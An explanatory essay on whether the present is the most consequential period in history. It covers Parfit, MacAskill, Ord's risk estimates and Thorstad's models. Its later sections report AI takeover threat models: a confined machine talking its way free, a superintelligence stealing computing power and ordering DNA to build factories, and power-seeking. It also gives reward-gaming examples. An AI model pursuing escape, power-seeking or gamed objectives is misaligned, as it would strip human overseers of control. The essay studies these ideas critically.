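# Is this the most consequential period in human history, and the last one humans will decide?

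## What the claim says and where it came from

The hinge of history claim is that the present is the most important time in human history. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), who thought that the next few centuries would settle whether humanity has a very long future or none. Most of the debate since then has taken place among philosophers and AI researchers close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the *Hinge of history* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, those who have endorsed the claim outright include Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The entry also calls the claim arguably implicit in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced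 AI.

Some people who accept the claim also expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon. They infer that whether and how to build those machines is the last major decision humans will make.

### Parfit's three statements

Parfit made the claim at least three times in thirty-one years, and the last version was the strongest. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the part of morality that deals with future generations matters most because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that science had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could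 then spread through the galaxy.

In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society, he extended the thought to the whole universe. He said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only humans can start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and "we could blow it, we could end it".

The philosopher MacAskill (2020) gathered these statements in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and noticed that in print Parfit asserts the claim in passing, and argues for it only in the talk. There, Parfit argues that a large asteroid or one of various other disasters could kill everyone while everyone lives on one planet. No single disaster of that kind could do so once people have settled several planets, so the time before they spread out is the most dangerous. This is a weak argument about the present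 because it applies equally to all the time humanity stays mostly on Earth, which MacAskill thinks may well be thousands or tens of thousands of years.

Parfit did argue for a premise that supports the claim. He asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though it is natural to think the opposite. According to the EA Forum's summary, his reason was that only extinction also prevents all future generations from being born, and most of the people who could ever live do not exist yet.

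That reasoning is one source of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main factor, or the main one, in what we should do. It also explains why this literature pays so much attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Many longtermists also accept the hinge of history claim. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had the impression that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this is the most influential century above 30 percent. He found this strange, because someone could easily believe that most value lies in the long-run future without believing that this century is the most influential, or the reverse.

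### Four claims under one phrase

"Most important" can mean at least four things here, and writers slide between them.

1. This period sees more change than any other.
2. This period is the most pivotal. The long-run future could go very different ways, and what happens now settles which, whether or not anyone knows it.
3. This period is the most influential. Someone who wants to do good can do more of it, in expectation, by spending a unit of resources now than by spending it at any other time.
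4. This is the last period in which humans make the large decisions.

The economic historian DeLong, in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, gives a clear case of the claim about change. He calls the years from 1870 to 2010 the most consequential in all of humanity's centuries. His evidence is an index of useful ideas that people discovered and put to work across the world economy. By his estimate it doubled about every 150 years between 1770 and 1870, and about every 35 years from then until 2010, a roughly twentyfold rise in all. (He admits that only a "foolhardy idiot" would commit himself to figures of this kind, and the contrast is large enough to survive a good deal of error.)

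None of this makes 1870 a fork, meaning a point where more than one lasting future is possible and events decide which one follows. If steam engines and textile mills had already made the later changes inevitable, the world changed enormously but had only one possible future. DeLong doubts that those changes were inevitable. He thinks that without the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and full globalisation, the world today might have five billion people, most of them very poor, and roughly the technology of 1895. Even if he is right, the period was pivotal only if that poverty would have lasted, rather than ending a century or two late.

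Statements about the present often address only half of what "pivotal" requires, a wide range of possible futures. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who holds that the near-term future has never before contained so wide a range of plausible and transformative paths. For the period to be pivotal, those paths must also lead to lasting differences. If they all led to much the same world by the year 3000, the choice among them would matter very little to the long run, even though it would matter a great deal to people now.

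Much of the debate therefore concerns lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions control the future for so long that later people cannot change them. No empire or religion has managed that so far. People who expect lock-in usually think it would come from superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system, or whoever controlled it, might gain enough power to set the course of the future, and the system would not age and die as human rulers do.

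The usual route to superintelligence in these arguments is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows very rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each improvement would speed up the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, think that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. By itself, this would support only the claim about change, but it would also support the claim about pivotality if something in those years became permanent.

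### The hunter-gatherer

A time can be pivotal without being influential, because the people living in it may not know that they can shape the future. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of finding this out. The time is extraordinarily pivotal but not influential. Giving the hunter-gatherer extra resources would benefit the long-run future only by luck, because they don't know there is anything to aim for. A pivotal time also doesn't need to be one of great change. The hunter-gatherer's grandchildren might live exactly as their grandparents did, even though the future of the species had already been decided.

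MacAskill also gives an opposite case, in which someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but didn't take it. That person changed nothing but was still highly influential by MacAskill's measure, which he calls influentialness, because it depends on how much good one could do, whether or not one does it.

The size of a period's events is also a poor guide to how much effect one person could have had. In his 2019 post, MacAskill suggests that the twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but that a single altruist could have had more direct effect in the seventeenth because only a fifth as many people were alive.

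People now might be in the same position as the hunter-gatherer, only with better tools. They might live at a real turning point in history but be so bad at predicting the results of their actions, or so mistaken about what is worth wanting, that they would do better to leave their resources to wiser successors. To answer this worry, one would have to show both that AI is about to transform the world and that somebody can tell which actions would make the outcome better.

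MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this version assumes humanity will survive, whereas Parfit thought our time matters because humanity may not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, work to prevent extinction would lose all its urgency. Mogensen suggests that the claim should instead concern the expected number of future people, which can be vast even if there is a fair chance of extinction soon. MacAskill had anticipated part of this problem. He thinks Parfit would accept only the conditional claim that *if* civilisation gets through the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Mogensen's change still seems right, because people deciding whether to guard against extinction cannot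 assume that they will escape it.

### The last human decisions

The fourth claim is about who decides humanity's future. Kim (2026), a professor at KAIST, a South Korean science university, writes in *Would you press the AI button with humanity on the line?* that people may have only a few years left in which they, and not AI, make those decisions.

In Parfit's view, the next few centuries decide only whether humans will have descendants, who would go on making choices for billions of years. He did not say that this is the last period humans will decide. A period can therefore be the most consequential without being the last that humans control. The last human decisions could also make no difference, if machines were bound to take over whatever people did and would behave the same way however people built them.

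Karnofsky, in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, distinguishes two versions of the claim. The first is that this is the most important century for humanity, because afterwards "humans as we know them" will no longer be the main force in world events, and this is their best chance to shape what follows. The second is that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever becomes the main force will lock in its values and spread them everywhere. He gives the first version at least an even chance, and the second at least 25 percent, if this century produces AI that can automate scientific and technological research. He describes these figures as rough indications of his own opinion, and says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call.

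Karnofsky points out that the first version is relative to a species. The most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one, perhaps when humans were starting to emerge. He considers the objection that earlier centuries must matter more because their effects have had longer to spread. He replies that those effects, like the hunter-gatherer's, were too chaotic for anyone to foresee.

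The word "humans" is also ambiguous. The main force after this century could be AI systems, digital people (computer simulations of human minds), or humans with engineered minds. Whether humans would have stopped deciding in the last two cases depends on whether the word covers only unenhanced humans, whose minds have not been shaped by genetic selection, brain implants or other engineering. Parfit, who looked forward to "supra-humans", might have seen no loss in such a handover, or at least not the same one.

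### How long is "now"?

Each of the four claims also changes with the length of the period. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, and Karnofsky speaks of one century. MacAskill's chapter is about "we, today", which in practice means our own lifetimes. He has since become much more sympathetic to the idea that the present is special, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he picked out the next five to ten years. His reason was that AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported the view of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that how humanity acts "over the next year" will be of great consequence for the world that follows. Wang's period is the shortest of these, but his claim is more modest in one respect, because he doesn't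 say the consequence will be the greatest in history.

A longer period makes the claim easier to satisfy. Parfit, Karnofsky and the MacAskill of 2025 can all be right if the decisive event comes in 2031, but only Parfit is right if it comes in 2250. So evidence for the long version may provide little support for the short one. Suppose we were certain that the decisive event would come in the next three hundred years but had no idea when. Each decade would then have one chance in thirty of containing it, and "this decade decides everything" would probably be false even though Parfit was right.

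Karnofsky imagines a series of such claims, each about a shorter period. Bacteria, if they could talk, might have claimed to live in the most important five-billion-year period, the one that would produce complex animals. The first complex animals could have claimed the most important eon, and someone in the Scientific Revolution the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080, thinking far faster than we do, might claim the most important decade, and a more advanced successor the most important day. Karnofsky says all of them could be right, because change has been speeding up and the short periods can fall within the long ones.

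The choice of start and end dates can also favor a particular conclusion. DeLong makes this complaint about the historian Eric Hobsbawm, whose "short twentieth century" runs from 1914 to 1991. DeLong says anyone who uses those dates will find it very hard not to tell some version of Hobsbawm's story about communism. DeLong's own dates, 1870 and 2010, fit the years of fast growth just as closely.

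### What hangs on the answer

People with money or time to give have to decide whether to use it now or later. MacAskill starts with compound interest, which at a real return of 5 percent a year makes a fund about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If the return also beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy grows sevenfold. A longtermist loses very little by waiting, because two centuries are a tiny part of a future that may last for billions of years. Longtermists therefore need a special reason to spend now, such as an unusually influential present. A pivotal present would not be enough, and neither would an influential century if its best decades are still to come.

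In 2019, MacAskill thought that even someone who gave the claim a 0.1 percent chance might be right to put significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true. The probability affects how much to spend that way and how much to save, or to spend on recruiting people who will care about the same things later.

The other practical question is how much caution a single decision deserves, and the pivotal and last-decision claims matter more for that. A parliament can repeal a bad tax law once it notices the mistake, which limits the harm, so it would be silly to spend thirty years studying the bill. When nobody can reverse a decision, that limit disappears, and long study or delay can be worthwhile even if it means giving up a great deal.

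Kim illustrates this with ten identical buttons, nine of which pay a trillion won while the tenth kills every human on Earth. He says no rational person would press one. The example is a little too simple because only one person is deciding. With AI, there are several decision-makers, and one who refuses to press doesn't stop the others.

The two questions can also have different answers. People who suspect they live at a decisive moment, but distrust their own judgement about it, have a weak case for large philanthropic bets and a strong case for avoiding anything irreversible. But someone convinced that this is the only year that matters may take risks or claim powers that he would refuse in any other year.

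## The view that humanity is in its most dangerous period

The present may be pivotal because it is so dangerous. According to the time of perils view, humanity faces unusually high existential risk for a limited period, and will be lastingly safe if it survives. What happens in this period would therefore determine whether humanity has a long future. Whether the period is also influential, in MacAskill's sense, depends on how much anyone can do about the danger.

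The phrase comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who MacAskill believes influenced Parfit. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan described a history that might repeat on many planets. Life forms and intelligence evolves slowly. Then, in a comparatively short time, the intelligent species discovers science, which lets it save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and so survive, while others perish. Sagan worried that power grows faster than the wisdom to hold back from using it.

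Ord gave the view its fullest defence in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In a talk the year before, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he dated the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic explosion. He argued that until then, humanity faced more danger from nature than from itself.

### Natural and human-made risk

The evidence about natural extinction risk is fairly good. Our species is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is harder to exclude, because a species facing it would still have had a 14 percent chance of surviving this long. Our survival is also hard to use as evidence, because we couldn't be here to observe a history in which our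 ancestors had died out.

Evidence from other species mostly avoids that problem. MacAskill estimates that a mammal species typically lasts around half a million years, which would mean a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than a typical mammal. Ord uses the fossil record to put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 per century on the extinction risk from all natural causes combined.

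No such record exists for the dangers people have made. Ord gave these estimates of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
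| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

(Ord lists natural pandemics apart from the other natural risks because air travel, dense populations and modern medicine have changed how they spread. Humanity's long survival therefore reveals less about them.)

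Ord estimates that existing human-made risks are about 30 times as large as natural risks, and that emerging risks are about 50 times as large as the existing human-made ones. AI alone accounts for more than half of his total of one in six. He says this total comes largely from his beliefs about AI, engineered pandemics and unknown risks, and he doesn't expect every reader to reach the same numbers.

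He also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, objects that even this range is surprisingly precise for such a subject. It also isn't clear whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that faithfully serve a tyrant.

Other pessimists have given similar estimates. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation an even chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by the same date. MichaelA points out that such estimates may agree only because people anchor on one another's figures. Ord's comparison of human-made and natural risk is more robust than his total, because even if the total were ten times too high, the human-made risk would still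 be well over a hundred times the natural one.

Four years after the book, Ord reassessed the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He had rated the risk from nuclear war so low partly because nobody knew of a way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

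Ord found the changes in pandemic and AI risk too mixed to say whether either risk had risen or fallen overall. He was somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had written about, were not agents by nature. But he expected people to build agents out of them, as they since have. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones so coarsely that none had changed much. Later, on The Generalist's podcast, he still put the total risk at roughly one in six.

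### Why the risk has to fall

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and about 1 chance in 9,000 of surviving fifty. Ord concludes that the dangerous period will last a few centuries at most, because people will either reduce the risk or be destroyed. This is a good argument that the period is short, but it doesn't show that the period is likely to end in safety. Anyone alive a million years from now would know that the risk had fallen, but that doesn't make humanity likely to survive that long.

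The time of perils view depends on extinction risk eventually falling. MacAskill notes that if the risk will be even higher in the future, those future times might matter more than ours. If it stays high forever, humanity can't expect a long future, which removes the main reason for thinking that preventing extinction now is enormously valuable.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

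v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 1/6, this comes to five centuries' worth of value.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

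fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to prevent extinction, but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. If r is 1/6, a 10 percent cut raises the chance of survival by one in sixty, and survivors can expect six centuries including this one, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk were ten times lower, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only one in six hundred, but survivors could expect sixty centuries, so the gain would be the same.

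A tenth of a century is still worth a great deal, because it means ten more years of everything good in human life. Thorstad disputes the much stronger claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, far beyond that of ending poverty, for example. In this model, removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

He tries several ways of rescuing the stronger claim without assuming that risk will fall. Measuring cuts in percentage points instead of proportions makes matters worse for the pessimist, because each point adds less value when the risk is high. With a risk of 1/6 per century, a 10 percent cut in the risk in every future century adds only two-thirds of a century's value. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk adds 0.6 of the present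 century's value.

Much faster growth in value does make a difference. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. By his formula, the gain is then worth about 109 centuries like the present one, even though the risk never falls. He doubts that such growth is realistic. It would also have to start soon, because humanity is unlikely to last long at that level of risk.

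The remaining possibility is that the perils end. Let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drop to a much lower level, s. The future after the perils is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than fv. The part after it is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent a century, that future is worth 9,999 centuries. If the risk falls right after this century, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent gains a sixtieth of that value, or about 167 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, humanity has a 19 percent chance of surviving the other nine, and the gain is about 32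 centuries.

The table gives the gain in centuries from the same 10 percent cut, starting from a risk of 1/6.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 17 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 167 | 32 | 0.12 |

So the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second is almost certain to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

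Greater pessimism about risk can also weaken the case here. If ten dangerous centuries lie ahead, someone who puts the risk at one in three per century should value a given proportional cut in that risk at about 9 centuries, compared with about 32 for someone who puts it at one in six.

### Danger that nobody can reduce

In the formulas, f appears as if one could choose it, but it depends on whether anyone can reduce the risk. If nobody can, f is zero and so is the gain, however great the danger. Such a time could still be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill says that a high but unalterable risk of extinction would be of historical interest only.

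A smaller danger can therefore make a time more influential than a larger one. Suppose the risk will fall to 0.01 percent per century after this one. If this century's risk is 1/6 and a billion dollars would cut it by a thousandth of its size, the money adds less than two centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 1 percent and the same money would halve it, the money adds about fifty. So Ord's table can't show by itself that the present is influential. That also depends on what people can do about each risk, and they understand the largest risks least.

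### Settling other planets

Thorstad raises a difficulty for any argument that risk will fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will grow. Ord himself expects it to grow with each century of technological progress unless people make a serious effort to protect themselves. To get the risk from one in six to 0.01 percent, they would have to reduce it by a factor of about 1,700.

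Like Parfit, Sagan proposed that humans spread beyond Earth so that no single disaster could kill everyone. He wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars.

But natural disasters make up a tiny part of the risk on Ord's list, so even if settlement removed all the natural risk, the total would still be about one in six. MacAskill adds that the chance of a major asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million a year, and that astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across.

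The larger risks could spread from Earth to a colony on Mars. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists there could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth, or that scientists able to design a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth would be unable to send it elsewhere. His pathogen argument is a little too quick, because a journey of several months would act as a quarantine against many diseases, and a self-sufficient colony might survive an attack aimed only at Earth. But he seems right about AI, which is the largest risk.

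The astronomer Milan Ćirković has a better argument for settlement on a larger scale. If nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread across many light years would have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star. That might make our distant descendants very safe. But spreading that far would take many millennia, and the table shows that little of the gain is left after fifty dangerous centuries. Some writers also think that rival settlements would bring new wars, which might raise the risk before it fell.

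### Wisdom and wealth

Ord places more hope in wisdom. He thinks of humanity as a single agent, still young, that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stayed much as they are. This would lead to what he calls existential security, where the risk is low and people have built the norms and institutions to keep it low.

That condition needn't mean a fixed low risk. Ord points out that humanity would last about a million centuries on average if the risk were one in a million per century, but could last longer if each century were slightly safer than the one before. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and fell by 1 percent of its current value each century, all future risks would add up to about 10 percent, leaving humanity with roughly a 90 percent chance of never destroying itself.

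Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would cut the risk so far. If humanity became more united, for example, a country with a twentieth of the world's people would have at most twenty times more reason to prevent extinction, because it would care about everyone instead of only its own citizens. That is a big change, but nowhere near enough to cut the risk that far. As for patience, some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

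The argument about unity is incomplete because it estimates how much more people would care, not how much safer they would become, and safety need not rise in proportion to concern. A ban on a dangerous technology may achieve almost nothing if one large country ignores it, but could remove most of the danger if everyone complies. Twenty times as much concern might be enough to secure full compliance. Still, Thorstad is right that anyone who expects this has to explain how it would happen.

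Ord provides some evidence on both sides. He had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, but during Covid people united for only a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines. British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic also disappointed him. But concern about AI causing human extinction spread quickly from academics to governments, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023. The disappointing response to Covid seems the better guide, because preparing for pandemics costs governments more than signing a declaration.

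Economic growth might reduce some of the danger even if people's character doesn't improve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they should move labour and research from making goods to making themselves safe. In his model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, much as pollution does in some rich countries.

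Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but gives reasons to doubt it. AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous because technology advances, and only indirectly because people consume more. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Finally, the model describes what a society would do if it spent its money in the best way. Each country would rather let others pay to protect the world, so actual spending is likely to fall well short. Wealth can still help, but the model gives only modest support to a forecast of what societies will do.

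### A well-aligned superintelligence

A superintelligence that reliably acted in humanity's interests would fit the model best. If one arrived this century, the perils could be short, which settling the stars could not achieve. It might also make the world far safer than better institutions could, by spotting new pathogens early, checking that every country kept its treaties, and continuing this work regardless of elections. Thorstad mentions this argument only in a footnote, in Bostrom's version, in which a single entity governs civilisation and manages its risks. He sets it aside because the questions about AI are too difficult to settle in one paper. His case against the time of perils therefore does not address what may be the strongest argument for it.

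However, the technology that might end the danger is also the largest source of it on Ord's list. Several rival superintelligences might be no safer together than several nuclear powers are now. And if one system gained enough control to prevent every catastrophe, it could also prevent people from correcting its mistakes or removing whoever commanded it. Ord counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so a machine could end the risk of extinction by causing another kind of existential catastrophe. The next section discusses this kind of lock-in.

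The time of perils view doesn't require confidence that AI will bring safety. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that, because of AI or for any other reason, the risk drops to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and that otherwise it stays at 1/6 per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent would then add about 17 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with a tenth of a century if the drop were impossible. If the chance of the drop were 1 in 1,000, the gain would be about a quarter of a century. To show that the gain is almost nothing, Thorstad would have to show that an early and deep fall in risk is extremely unlikely, but his objections show only that the arguments for one are inconclusive.

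## The view that the intelligence explosion is the last fork humans control

A machine powerful enough to end the time of perils could also take most other large decisions away from humans. Some writers conclude that the intelligence explosion is the last fork humans control. This claim about who decides the future grew out of an older, more modest claim about who invents things.

### From the last invention to the last challenge

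The older claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

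If the proviso holds and the machine is docile, humans can stop inventing and still keep making decisions. They might have more to decide, because the machine's inventions would make more things possible. Human control ends only if the machine isn't docile, and the argument about machines designing machines doesn't establish whether it will be. Some quotations leave out the proviso, including the one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which ends with a full stop after "ever make".

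Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge agreed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, whereas Good had thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

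Vinge considered two ways of controlling such a machine and rejected both. The first was to confine it. He asked us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. They would have about half a minute for every year we spent planning, and sooner or later we would give them "helpful advice" that happened to set us free. The second was to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would build machines without them.

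Vinge also thought that, because of competition, nobody could prevent the event if it was possible at all. Even if every government feared it, each would expect the others to go ahead. But he added that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the conditions in which it starts. So for Vinge the fork concerns how superhuman intelligence arrives, not whether it does. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. If nobody can tell which nudge is right, people today are like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, who lives at a pivotal time but cannot make good use of it.

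Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "our entire future may hinge" on which top goal people give the first superintelligence. When his book *Superintelligence* came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him as saying that this is "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether we succeed or fail. It would be the last because humans would either be dead or powerless, or have a superintelligence to deal with whatever came next.

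The economics writer Smith (2026) argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny is already mostly out of its control. He says people keep rabbits as pets because they can restrain them, but living with AI will be like sleeping next to a tiger. Kim, also writing in 2026, thinks people may have a few years of control left and asks whether they should stop AI development, even briefly, while they can. If Smith is right, humans may already have passed the last fork. But his evidence is that AI systems win mathematics medals and write most kinds of software. This shows that they are intelligent, but not that they are powerful, and they still depend on people to pay for their electricity.

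### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the full argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems take over AI research, and their abilities soon go far beyond those of humans.
2. These systems, or the people who command them, gain decisive power. That is, nobody else can stop them from doing what they want.
3. They can make that power last.
4. They therefore take all the later forks, and everyone else has no say.

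Good's point about inventions depends only on the automation of research. The claims of Vinge, Smith and Kim also depend on machines gaining decisive power, but not on any particular machine keeping it, since the human era could end in endless struggles between machines whose goals change every week. The claims of Yudkowsky and Bostrom depend on the whole argument, because they think the goals of the first superintelligence could settle what happens for as long as intelligent life from Earth exists.

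The conclusion also depends on who holds power. If a few people command the machines, some humans still control the later forks, but everyone else has lost control of them.

### From ability to power

A later section covers the evidence that AI will automate AI research. Even if it does, being smarter than everyone else doesn't automatically bring power over them, since many smart people have little power over others.

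Bostrom argues that once one superintelligence exists, making another costs little more than the hardware to run it on, so there could soon be a great many. They could develop technology much faster than people can, including weapons that might safely disarm a nuclear power. The change from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might also take days rather than years. He concludes that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its top goal.

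If the intelligence explosion takes a week, a competitor six months behind has no chance of catching up before the leader can act, but if it takes ten years, that competitor stays close behind throughout. In Yudkowsky's description of the fast case, an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and works out how to design proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build tiny factories of its own. In the slower case, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually takes over the world's mental work. The economy might double every few months, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress, and people have some chance to react.

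Humans might also lose control gradually in the slower case, as a later section discusses, but there might be no particular moment at which they lost it. The slower the change, the less it resembles a fork where anyone could recognise the choice and make it.

### Would machines seek power?

A system that could take control might not want to, but the usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky points out that someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people needs matter and energy, and so does someone who wants to fill it with giant cheesecakes. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means. If this is true, an AI could harm people without ill will, because it had other uses for the things they need.

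Yudkowsky combines this with two other claims. The first is that a highly intelligent mind can have almost any goal, because knowing how to make paperclips doesn't lead a mind to care about something better. The second is that human values are too complicated to sum up safely for a machine in a phrase like "make humans happy". Together, these claims suggest that people could easily build a very capable system with the wrong goals, and that it would compete with them for resources.

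Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if machines care so little about such things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

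People who expect this usually say that machines will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from the ones humans want them to have. Thorstad replies that almost any machine will be misaligned to some degree, even if it only cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument depends on severe misalignment, but the well-known examples are mild or come from very simple systems. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of a red Lego brick's bottom face, hoping it would stack the red brick on a blue one. Instead, it learned to turn the red brick upside down. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but in a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

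The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more frightening, imaginary example: a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which was not the best language model available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to interpret an instruction so stupidly.

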